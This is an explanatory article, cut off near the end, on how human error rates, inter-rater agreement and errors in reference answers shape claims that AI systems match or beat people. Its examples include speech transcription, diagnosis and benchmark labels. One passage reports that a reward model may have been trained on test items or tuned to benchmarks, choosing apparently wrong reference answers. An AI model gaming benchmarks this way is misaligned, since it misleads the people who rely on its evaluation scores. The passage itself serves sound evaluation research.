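# Missing human error rates and the AI capability claims that depend on them

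## What a human error rate is and which AI claims need one

A human error rate is the share of items that a specified group of people gets wrong under specified conditions, judged against a reference. An item can be a word in a recording, a diagnosis, a billing code, or a document that a lawyer has to mark as relevant or irrelevant. AI developers and vendors often compare their systems with people, using phrases such as "expert level", "near human" and "more accurate than manual work". Checking these claims requires knowing how often people err on the same work. In many fields, nobody has measured that rate, or the available measurements come from different work.

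A human baseline is narrower than a human error rate. It is people's measured performance on the same items as the AI system, scored in the same way. The error rate that a hospital finds when it audits its coders is a human error rate, but it is not a baseline for a system tested on other records. Both measures depend on reference answers, the answers a test treats as correct. People usually produced those too, so they contain mistakes.

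### The conditions behind the percentage

A percentage alone doesn't specify who the people were, how much time and which tools they had, whether anyone checked their work, or what counted as an error. Some of these choices change the figure severalfold.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, gave diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians got 20% right. Microsoft's diagnostic system got 80% of the cases right, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. The test conditions help explain the physicians' 80% error rate, since they were generalists and the journal publishes these cases as challenges. The rate applies to those physicians on those cases and is not an error rate for medicine as a whole.

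A human error rate also depends on whether it measures one person or several people combined. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reviews early comparisons, including one in which 15 listeners transcribed business news read aloud. Individually, they got 1.9% of the words wrong. A majority vote among three of them reduced this to 0.5%.

Time has a comparable effect. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes speech recordings and transcripts to researchers, had telephone calls transcribed at two levels of care. As Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, relate, transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, likewise found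 more agreement under careful methods, in a study that covered three languages. (These figures count disagreements between people, not errors against a reference. Agreement, or its chance-corrected form kappa, only sets bounds on accuracy.)

The human error rate also depends on whether errors are counted before or after a colleague corrects the worker's first draft. The customer may only see the corrected version.

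The definition of an error can matter as much as the people do. Nori and colleagues graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and above as correct. A doctor who named the right disease but left out a secondary detail therefore scored a success, while one who found the right category of disease and the wrong cause scored a failure. Transcription has a starker case. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, bought four grades of human transcript of the same telephone calls. In all four, about 97% of the words that the transcribers typed were right. If omissions count as errors, though, the error rates run from 4.3% to 13%. (The two worst transcripts had no speaker labels, which forced a rougher method of scoring, so part of that spread may be artificial.)

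*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

### Three kinds of claim

An absolute score, such as "98% accurate", is the share of a system's answers that match the reference answers. It can be correct or incorrect even if nobody has measured how well people do the same task. Readers still tend to infer a comparison with people, because 98% sounds like expert performance.

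A claim that compares a system with people, such as "better than experts" or "human parity", always needs a human error rate, because whether the claim is true depends on that rate. Suppose a system errs on 2% of items, or 200 in 10,000. If people doing the same work err on 0.1%, they make 10 mistakes. The system makes twenty times as many, so "near human" is false, however close 98% looks to 99.9%. If people err on 2%, the two are level. If people err on 10%, they make 1,000 mistakes, and the system would remove four out of every five. The claim "98% accurate" is true in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the human error rate.

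A claim that a system is fit for use ("good enough to index the archive") depends on how much harm a mistake does, how many mistakes the user can accept, and whether anyone will catch them later. Sometimes the limit is an outside requirement. If it allows one error in a thousand, a system with a 2% error rate fails, even if it replaces people with a 10% error rate, who also fail to meet it. A claim needs a human error rate when its standard is current practice, as in "no worse than the clerks we have".

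Even an equal error rate may not be enough, because people and machines can make different mistakes. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) compared human and machine transcripts with similar overall error rates. People more often left words out, while the machine more often wrote the wrong word. On calls between friends and relatives, the machine was 80% more likely than the transcribers to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or verb. That difference matters to someone searching the recordings for a name.

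### Where a quoted human figure comes from

The best source for a human error rate is a test of people on the same items as the AI. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians and AI systems worked through the same primary care cases, and 20.7% of the physicians' results were rated poor or very poor, compared with 5.3% for the clinical system Doctorina and 4.7% for the language model Opus. Some published human baselines do not meet this standard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found a well-known language test in which people had answered as little as 3% of the questions in one task, while the systems answered all of them.

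A borrowed figure is a human error rate measured on different material or a different task, which a later writer reuses for comparison. It may be sound for the material and task it came from. But a percentage alone doesn't show where it came from, and after a few citations readers assume it was measured on the task at hand.

A guaranteed figure is an accuracy level that a supplier promises in a contract or an advertisement. The supplier can promise it without measuring anything, since it may only determine when a customer can complain. It also applies to a particular product, not to people in general. Among the transcripts that Faria and colleagues bought, one company's "verbatim" grade, at $2.75 a minute, had 4.3% of words wrong, while its "first draft" grade, at $0.79 a minute, had 13%.

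Reports often assume, usually without saying so, that the human error rate is zero. When a test uses one set of human answers as the reference, it counts those answers as correct even where they are wrong. A 2% error rate for a system then means that it disagreed with the reference on 2% of items, including any where the person made the mistake. On such a test, a system can at best tie with the people who gave the reference answers.

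Often there is no human figure at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recorded a human baseline for 146 benchmarks and none for 305. Without a baseline, readers have to imagine a person to compare the system with. If they imagine an expert who never makes mistakes, they may reject a system that would have reduced errors, and if they imagine a bored clerk, they may accept one that increases them.

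*The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes both distortions. People who debate whether AI should replace doctors tend to compare it with an idealised doctor, while published comparisons use real performance, which can be poor. Collins's example is a study that compared ChatGPT with physicians answering questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers and 22% of the physicians' to be good or very good. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and some were a single curt sentence. The 22% is a measured human figure, but it comes from volunteers writing quick replies on a forum, so it would be a poor baseline for a clinic.

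### Conversational speech recognition

The best documented dispute over a human figure concerns the transcription of telephone calls. The measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ number of words in the reference

Most of the work used Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on a set topic. A 2000 test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adds a portion called CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

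For about twenty years, the usual human error rate given for transcribing telephone conversations was 4%. It goes back to a 1997 article by Lippmann, which compared it with 43% for a good machine of the time. Court reporters and temporary employees made the transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then validated more than 14,000 words of them, listening repeatedly, inspecting the waveform and voting on the hard passages. The procedure was respectable, but Lippmann's source for the result is a "personal communication", so nobody else could examine the data. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still gave "around 4%" as the human rate and reported 8.0% for IBM's own system. By then researchers were testing on the calls from 2000, so the 4% came from different calls.

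*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured the human error rate directly. Microsoft sent recordings to a commercial transcription vendor every week, and one week the researchers included the test calls without saying so. As usual, one transcriber typed each segment from scratch and a second listener corrected it. The human error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the paper announced human parity.

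Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9% looked high, so they ran their own test, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They used three transcribers and a senior checker, all picked for the quality of their past work and briefed on the conventions behind the reference transcripts. The transcribers spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recording on their first pass. After checking, the best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, and they wrote that it had not reached human performance.

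| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, ordinary checked work | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, then 5.6 | 8.7, then 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, then 5.1 | 6.9, then 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, then 5.2 | 8.0, then 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
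| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft's system was much less accurate than people if the human error rate is the borrowed 4%, about as accurate if it is Microsoft's 5.9% (the difference of a tenth of a point was not statistically significant), and less accurate if it is IBM's 5.1%. IBM said its own system had not reached parity, though it would have passed Microsoft's test on both sets of calls. On Switchboard, that system's 5.5% error rate was lower than the first IBM transcriber's checked rate but higher than the checked rates of the other two. On CallHome, every IBM transcriber beat both systems, even before their work was checked, and only Microsoft's human figure supports a claim of parity.

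Stolcke and Droppo, who had worked on the Microsoft experiment, trace the gap to how the transcribers worked. Microsoft's transcribers received short segments one at a time, as the machine did, while IBM's could hear the whole conversation, which probably helped most with the informal conversations in CallHome. A buyer can use Microsoft's error rate to judge whether the machine matches ordinary professional output, while IBM's is closer to what people can achieve when they try hard. More transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would presumably do better still, and Stolcke and Droppo ask "where to draw the line on human effort". That question has no technical answer, and the term "parity" doesn't specify how much effort to assume.

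Five months after IBM's paper, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported a machine error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's human figure, in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. They now described human performance as a range that depends on effort.

Error rates also depend on how transcripts are scored. When Mansfield and colleagues rescored Microsoft's human transcripts of Switchboard, they got an error rate of 7.0%, where Stolcke and Droppo had reported 6.2% as an average over speakers. They attributed the difference to probable differences in how each team standardised the text before counting errors, such as whether a contraction is one word or two. The machine's rate rose by the same amount, from 6.1% to 6.9%, so its lead over the human transcripts stayed at 0.1 percentage points. Comparing the old machine rate with the new human rate would have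 inflated that lead to 0.9 points.

By 2022 a research system was clearly more accurate than the human transcripts anyone could buy, but commercial systems were not. Faria and colleagues measured an error rate of 2.3% on Switchboard for a newer IBM research system, against 4.3% for the best human service they bought and 4.5% for the best commercial system when it had to work from whole recordings. They had first hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but none of the machines', which if anything favoured the humans.

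## What disagreement between people says about their accuracy

Even where nobody has measured a human error rate, someone may have given the same items to two people and counted how often their answers matched. When this inter-rater agreement is low, it can show that people are often wrong and set a minimum on their error rate. It can't show that they are right, however high it is, though writers often quote it as if it measured accuracy.

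### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. With more than two people, it is the average over all pairs. Some agreement can come from chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of annotators (people who label data) searching a 19,000-word text for the roughly 200 words that describe the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with no word in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

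Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two people would give the same answer if each answered at random but used each answer as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers label 100 documents as relevant or irrelevant, first from a collection where relevant documents are common and then from one where they are rare.

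| | Relevant documents common | Relevant documents rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers say relevant | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first says relevant | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says relevant | 5 | 5 |
| Both say irrelevant | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the first collection, each lawyer calls half the documents relevant. By chance, they would both say "relevant" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of documents and "irrelevant" on another 25%, so expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second collection, each lawyer calls 7% of the documents relevant. Expected agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 87%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

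The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the lawyers agreed on only 2 of the 12 rare-case documents that at least one of them called relevant. But kappa can also be too harsh. If nearly all the documents really are irrelevant, two lawyers may agree because they both read well, yet the formula treats most of that agreement as luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes this criticism and adds that it is unrealistic to model chance in expert work as people guessing every answer.

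Kappa is undefined when both reviewers put every item in the same category. In *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a review of medical studies from Nigeria, the two main reviewers agreed on 82% of the titles and abstracts they screened, with a kappa of 0.50. In two other pairs, both reviewers excluded every article in their small batch, so their expected agreement was 100% and the formula divided zero by zero. Reporting the full table of answers avoids most of these problems.

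Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The advantage of Krippendorff's alpha is that some disagreements can count for more than others. If the weight is the squared difference between two ratings on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, while a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha also works with several raters, even if some skipped items. Computational linguists usually accept values above 0.8 as reliable, according to Artstein.

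A single coefficient can hide low agreement on part of the data. In one of Artstein's examples, four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies, and alpha was 0.79. It was also 0.79 for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which were about half the data. The raters could tell evasive replies from direct ones but agreed little on which evasive replies were more coherent.

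### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose a hospital trains two clerks from a manual that gives the wrong code for a common operation. The clerks will agree on every record of that operation and be wrong every time. Artstein therefore treats reliable annotation as necessary but not sufficient for correct annotation.

Even when people don't share a rule, their agreement rate doesn't determine their accuracy. If there are two possible answers and people make mistakes independently, two people who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but two people who are each right 10% of the time will also agree on 82%.

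Mistakes are often not independent. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested examiners on pairs of fingerprints whose true source was known. The examiners in this analysis wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. They estimated that when one examiner made this mistake, a second had a 19% chance of making it too, about twice what independent errors would give. A second examiner would still catch most of these errors, but fewer than the 8.8% error rate suggests.

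Training people to a common standard also tends to raise agreement, whether or not the standard is right. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on courses that taught 751 pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1, which affects the choice of treatment. The reference was the consensus of three experts from the company that made the test. At a cutoff of 50% of cells, the trainees' results fell on the same side as the experts' 87.3% of the time. In one sample, the experts' figure was 60% and the trainees' average was 44.6%, with nearly half of the trainees below the cutoff. The comparison counts those trainees as wrong, and they may well have been, but the agreement figures can't show whether they or the experts were closer to the true value.

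### How low agreement limits accuracy

If a question has one right answer and two people answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two people agree on 81% of items and differ on the other 19%. Their error rates must then add up to at least 19%, so their average error rate is at least 9.5% and their average accuracy is at most 90.5%. This halving rule holds whenever each item has one right answer.

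Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a slightly lower limit by adding an assumption about how people's correct answers go together. The argument has four steps:

1. Two people agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. Their agreement is therefore at least the share of items that both get right.
2. The share that both get right equals the second person's accuracy, multiplied by the first person's accuracy on the items that the second gets right.
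3. Assume that the first person does at least as well on those items as on items in general. The share that both get right is then at least the product of their two accuracies.
4. If both have accuracy p, agreement is at least p², so p is at most the square root of agreement.

With 81% agreement, average accuracy is at most √0.81, or 90%. The human error rate is at least 10%.

Step 3, the positive-correlation assumption, is usually plausible because some items are easy for everyone and people with similar backgrounds tend to know similar things. Xu and colleagues checked it by asking ten online workers to pick the most common shape in each of 100 images. The workers were right 54.2% of the time overall, and 58.6% of the time on images that another worker got right.

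The assumption fails if people know different things. Suppose two medical coders, one who knows only cardiology and one who knows only orthopaedics, code an equal mix of records from the two fields. Each is right on half the records, and they never agree. The square root of their agreement rate is zero, but their average accuracy is 50%. The halving rule gives the correct limit of 50%.

Step 4 also assumes that the two people are equally accurate. If one is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. The square root of 0.60 is about 77%, which is below their true average accuracy of 80%. Xu and colleagues therefore prove a stricter version that averages agreement over all pairs, including each person paired with themselves, which counts as 100% agreement. The resulting limit allows for unequal accuracy but is looser. If different people agree on 81% of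 items on average, the limit is about 95% for two people and 91% for ten, and it approaches 90% as the panel grows. For a small panel, the halving rule gives a tighter limit than the strict version and needs fewer assumptions.

The agreement rate doesn't give a minimum for human accuracy. Step 1 doesn't count the items on which both people give the same wrong answer, and the rate doesn't limit how many there are. If a task has several possible answers, 81% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from zero to about 90%. An evaluator can use this agreement rate to reject a claim that people are 95% accurate, but not to support a claim that they are 85% accurate.

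### Certifying that a model beats the average annotator

Xu and colleagues also show how to put a minimum on a model's accuracy without knowing the true answers. They first pool the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model agrees with the result. Where the pooled answer is right, agreeing with it means being right. Agreement and accuracy can only come apart where the pooled answer is wrong:

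accuracy − agreement = share of items where the panel is wrong and the model is right − share where the model repeats the panel's mistake

The model's agreement with the panel is a lower bound on the model's accuracy if, on the items the panel gets wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it gives the panel's wrong answer. Xu and colleagues call this a mild condition because even random guessing meets it.

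The certification procedure compares the two limits. It takes the maximum for average human accuracy from the annotators' agreement with each other, and the minimum for the model from its agreement with the pooled answers. If the model's minimum is higher, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, apart from sampling error. For N items, the chance that a measured agreement rate is off by more than t in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nt²). Xu and colleagues divide the gap between the limits into an allowance for each measurement, and subtract the two resulting chances from 1 to get a confidence score. (A model can pass because human agreement is not a ceiling for machines, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show with simulations.)

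They applied the procedure to language models published between 2018 and 2020, which are far weaker than current ones. The task in one dataset is to rate a sentence's sentiment from negative to positive, using either two or five grades. In the other, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as inference.

| Task and model | Maximum for average human accuracy | Strict maximum | Model's agreement with pooled answers | Confidence score |
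|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two grades: BERT-large | 93.9% | 96.0% | 94.9% | below 0 |
| Sentiment, two grades: StructBERT | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 47% to 62% |
| Sentiment, five grades: best model | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | none |
| Inference: Radford and colleagues' transformer | 87.9% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 85% to 93% |
| Inference: SemBERT | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | above 99.9% |

Four models in the table exceed the human maximum, but only SemBERT does so with high confidence. (A score below zero means the method gives no assurance.) The inference test had 10,000 items and the two-grade sentiment test only 1,821, so the same gap is much weaker evidence on the sentiment test. No model exceeded the human maximum on the five-grade task, but that doesn't show people were better, since both limits may be far from the true accuracies.

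The scores use the lower of the two human limits, which is not strictly guaranteed. This makes little difference, because applying the halving rule to the same agreement data gives maximums of 94.1% for two-grade sentiment and 88.6% for inference, and the same four models exceed them. A much greater risk to the verdicts is that the condition on the model fails, because these models learned from labels that people produced in the same annotation projects.

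Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. Everyone gets 900 of them right. The other 100 are misleading, and each person has a 60% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of other people. The average annotator gets 940 items right. Two annotators agree on 952 items on average, so the human maximum is √0.952, or 97.6%. In a large enough panel, the majority answer is wrong on all 100 misleading items. A model that has learned to answer as the majority does will agree with the pooled answers on every item. It passes the comparison with 100% against 97.6%, but its true accuracy is 90%, below the average annotator's 94%.

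Xu and colleagues tested their condition on the shape task and a similar task with colours. On shape images where the workers' pooled answer was wrong, the weaker vision model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. But these models had learned to detect objects in computer-generated images, and their answers came from counting the objects they detected. They could not have learned the workers' mistakes, so the test provides little evidence about a model trained on human labels.

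Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining true answers for a small number of items and checking the assumptions on those. The number may need to be larger than "small" suggests, because only the panel's mistakes are informative. If the pooled answers are wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 items will contain about ten mistakes. Xu and colleagues also warn that the assumptions can fail if annotators collude.

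### Why people disagree

These limits all assume that each item has one right answer. On the five-grade sentiment task, two annotators chose the same grade about 44% of the time. If every sentence has one correct grade, their average accuracy can be at most 66%. But two attentive readers can reasonably differ over whether a sentence is "positive" or "very positive", and counting those differences as mistakes would overstate the human error rate.

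Some disagreement is plain carelessness. Someone misreads the item or clicks the wrong button, and would have answered correctly with more attention. In other cases the item is ambiguous, and the same person might go either way on different days. People can also hold steady but different standards. Artstein cites a study in which readers with medical training took phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" to express a higher likelihood than lay readers did. Telling either group to be more careful wouldn't remove that difference. (Doctors write these notes for other doctors, so the medical readers were probably closer to what the writers meant.)

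Asking the same person again can help separate these causes. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how often people agree with each other and how often they repeat their own answers. If they repeat their own answers but differ from one another, they probably hold different views. If they also change their own answers, the items are probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. Repetition alone can't distinguish ambiguity from carelessness, so researchers sometimes add items with an obvious answer to catch raters who aren't paying attention.

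To test this, the researchers had 16 people label 200 short texts, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, and label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. By the halving rule, if each text had one right answer, at least 13% of the answers were wrong, whatever that right answer was. The proposed diagnosis did less well. Two experts independently classified the texts as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective, but they often disagreed, and their final classifications didn't match the patterns of agreement.

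Experts are also inconsistent. Ulery and colleagues retested 72 of their fingerprint examiners after about seven months, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions. Most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive", which suggests borderline cases more than reversals of opinion. Examiners repeated only 69% of the identifications they had rated difficult, compared with 92% of the rest. On prints from different fingers, they disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. Much of the apparent difference between examiners was therefore each examiner's own inconsistency.

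The retest also included 226 true matches that the examiners had wrongly ruled out the first time. They repeated the mistake on 30% of them, correctly identified only 21% (47) as matches, and declined to reach a conclusion on most of the rest.

Pathologists' consistency depends heavily on the diagnosis. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, a benign abnormality. A single consistency figure for pathologists would therefore depend mostly on the mix of cases.

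Annotators can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, yet alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, against 0.61 for similarity of form. The annotators seem to genuinely differ over what counts as the same meaning, and averaging their ratings would hide this.

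A person can also be consistent on one part of a task but not on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the segment boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in all three myths.

An annotator's consistency with their own earlier work isn't evidence of accuracy either. The annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), who analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, was more than 99% consistent over weeks or months. But the comparison used phrases that recur almost word for word, where consistency is easiest. The paper also points out that a second annotator might have applied the annotation scheme differently.

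When people score the same items a second time, their new scores sometimes agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. Two of them scored 250 texts again, and their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. Presumably they had come to interpret the scale more similarly, which would mean that unclear instructions caused part of the first round's disagreement.

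Working conditions may matter too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The paper attributes the longer delays to academic pressure, which spread the later work over more days. The pattern doesn't establish that the delay caused the disagreement. People who label the same tweet within a minute may be working side by side, and if they discuss their answers, their agreement no longer measures how often people agree when they work independently.

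## How errors in the reference answers limit a test

Mistakes in the reference answers can make a system's score differ from the share of items it gets right. The size of the difference depends on how often the reference is wrong and on whether the system makes the same mistakes.

### A yes/no test with independent errors

Suppose every item has one correct answer, either yes or no. The system is right on a share a of the items, and the reference on a share r. They match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If the system is no more likely to err where the reference errs than elsewhere, their errors are independent, and:

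observed score = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the reference is 95% accurate, a perfect system scores only 95%, because it loses credit wherever the reference is wrong. A system that is 98% accurate scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%.

| True accuracy | Score against a 95% accurate reference |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% |
| 98% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 86.0% |

The formula applies to people as well as machines, so two people who are each 95% accurate agree on only 90.5% of items. As long as errors are independent and the reference is right more than half the time, mistakes in the reference don't change the order of the people and systems it scores. They do shrink the gaps between scores. When the reference is 95% accurate, each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.9 points to the score. If items have many possible answers, independent mistakes rarely coincide, and the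 score is close to a·r.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

A machine can score higher than the rate at which two people agree, although researchers often call that rate the ceiling on machine performance. In the table, any system that is more than 95% accurate scores above the 90.5% agreement between two people. Both people's mistakes lower their agreement, while a system's score is lowered by one person's mistakes and its own, which may be fewer than a second person's.

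Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the ceiling claim in research on language processing. They and a professional literature search service found six papers that stated it explicitly, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. The search service then looked for counterexamples and found six other papers, with 20 systems that had scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Across these systems, median agreement was 0.75 and median performance was 0.836. Performance was mostly measured as F1, which combines recall (the share of relevant items found) and precision (the share of found items that are relevant).

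Because the search was for counterexamples, it can't show how common they are. The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because some researchers compare F1 with kappa, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the cases aren't noise, because agreement and performance were strongly correlated (0.81) among the 20 systems. This is weak evidence, since selecting only cases where performance exceeds agreement makes the two rise together even if they are unrelated. But if agreement were a strict ceiling on performance, there would be no counterexamples.

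Richie and colleagues used simulations to show how a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In their first experiment, two simulated annotators gave yes/no answers at random, with a probability of "yes" that depended on a single property of the item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the training labels and compared its answers with each annotator's. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58.

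The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer. Suppose annotators answer "yes" to an item 70% of the time. Two of them will agree on it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always outputs "yes" will match either one 70% of the time.

The second experiment varied how far the annotators' standards differed, how consistent they were, how much the model's answers varied at random, and how much weight the annotators gave to a property that the model couldn't see. The model came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations. It also came out ahead in the combination that the researchers considered realistic, where the annotators' kappa was 0.61. When the annotators' standards differed, the model learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where the model fell behind, the annotators gave weight to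 the property it couldn't see, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy.

These simulations show that human agreement doesn't always limit model performance, but they don't show how often real models exceed it. Agreement and model performance still correlated across the repetitions of the first experiment (0.48), so low agreement is a reason to expect low scores.

### The ceiling that does exist, and how a system can exceed it

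If errors are independent and the reference is right more than half the time, no system can score above r, the accuracy of the reference. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which two people of that accuracy would agree with each other.

Contradictory reference answers also limit the highest possible score. If a test contains the same photograph twice with different labels, a system that gives the same answer both times can earn at most one of the two points. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) estimated this kind of limit for locating and naming objects in photographs. Using 5,000 images from the large LVIS dataset that had been annotated twice, they estimated a maximum score between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best models were already scoring at the upper end of that range. The estimate is based on differences between annotators, so it may be too low for the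 same reason that 90.5% is too low in the yes/no example.

A system can score higher than the accuracy of the reference answers by repeating their mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items and the reference answers are wrong on 50 of them. A system answers 940 of the other 950 correctly and repeats 40 of the 50 mistakes, so it scores 98%. Its true accuracy is 95%, because it is right on those 940 items and on the 10 where it disagreed with a wrong reference answer. A perfect system would score 95% on this test and rank below it.

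A system can learn the same mistakes that appear in a test's reference answers when its training labels come from the same people or the same instructions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 image classifiers on mislabeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, whose labels could be corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' systematic mistakes.

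The way the researchers found the wrong labels probably exaggerates the reversal. They used a model called ResNet-50 to pick out suspicious labels, which favours photographs where that model, and perhaps its smaller relative ResNet-18, disagreed with the original label.

A more recent case involves reward models, which rate the answers of other AI systems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined preference tests, where the task is to pick the better answer to a prompt. On items whose reference answer appeared to be wrong, one high-scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, still chose the reference answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from the answers alone.

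### One score and two unknowns

An evaluator who knows r can solve the formula for a. If r is unknown, the score doesn't determine a. Each row below is consistent with a score of 93.2%, still assuming independent errors.

| If the reference's accuracy is | The system's accuracy is |
|---|---|
| 93.2% | 100% |
| 94% | 99.1% |
| 95% | 98% |
| 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 98% | 95% |
| 100% | 93.2% |

The system could be perfect, or it could be wrong on 68 items in 1,000. It could be more or less accurate than the people who wrote the reference. Testing more items makes the 93.2% figure more precise but doesn't help to choose between the rows.

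It also matters whether the system's errors are independent of the reference's. If the evaluator knows that the reference is 95% accurate but not whether the system shares its mistakes, the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 88.2%, if it repeats every mistake in the reference, to 98.2%, if it repeats none.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem, in which people mark each of a system's answers correct or incorrect. It distinguishes three situations.

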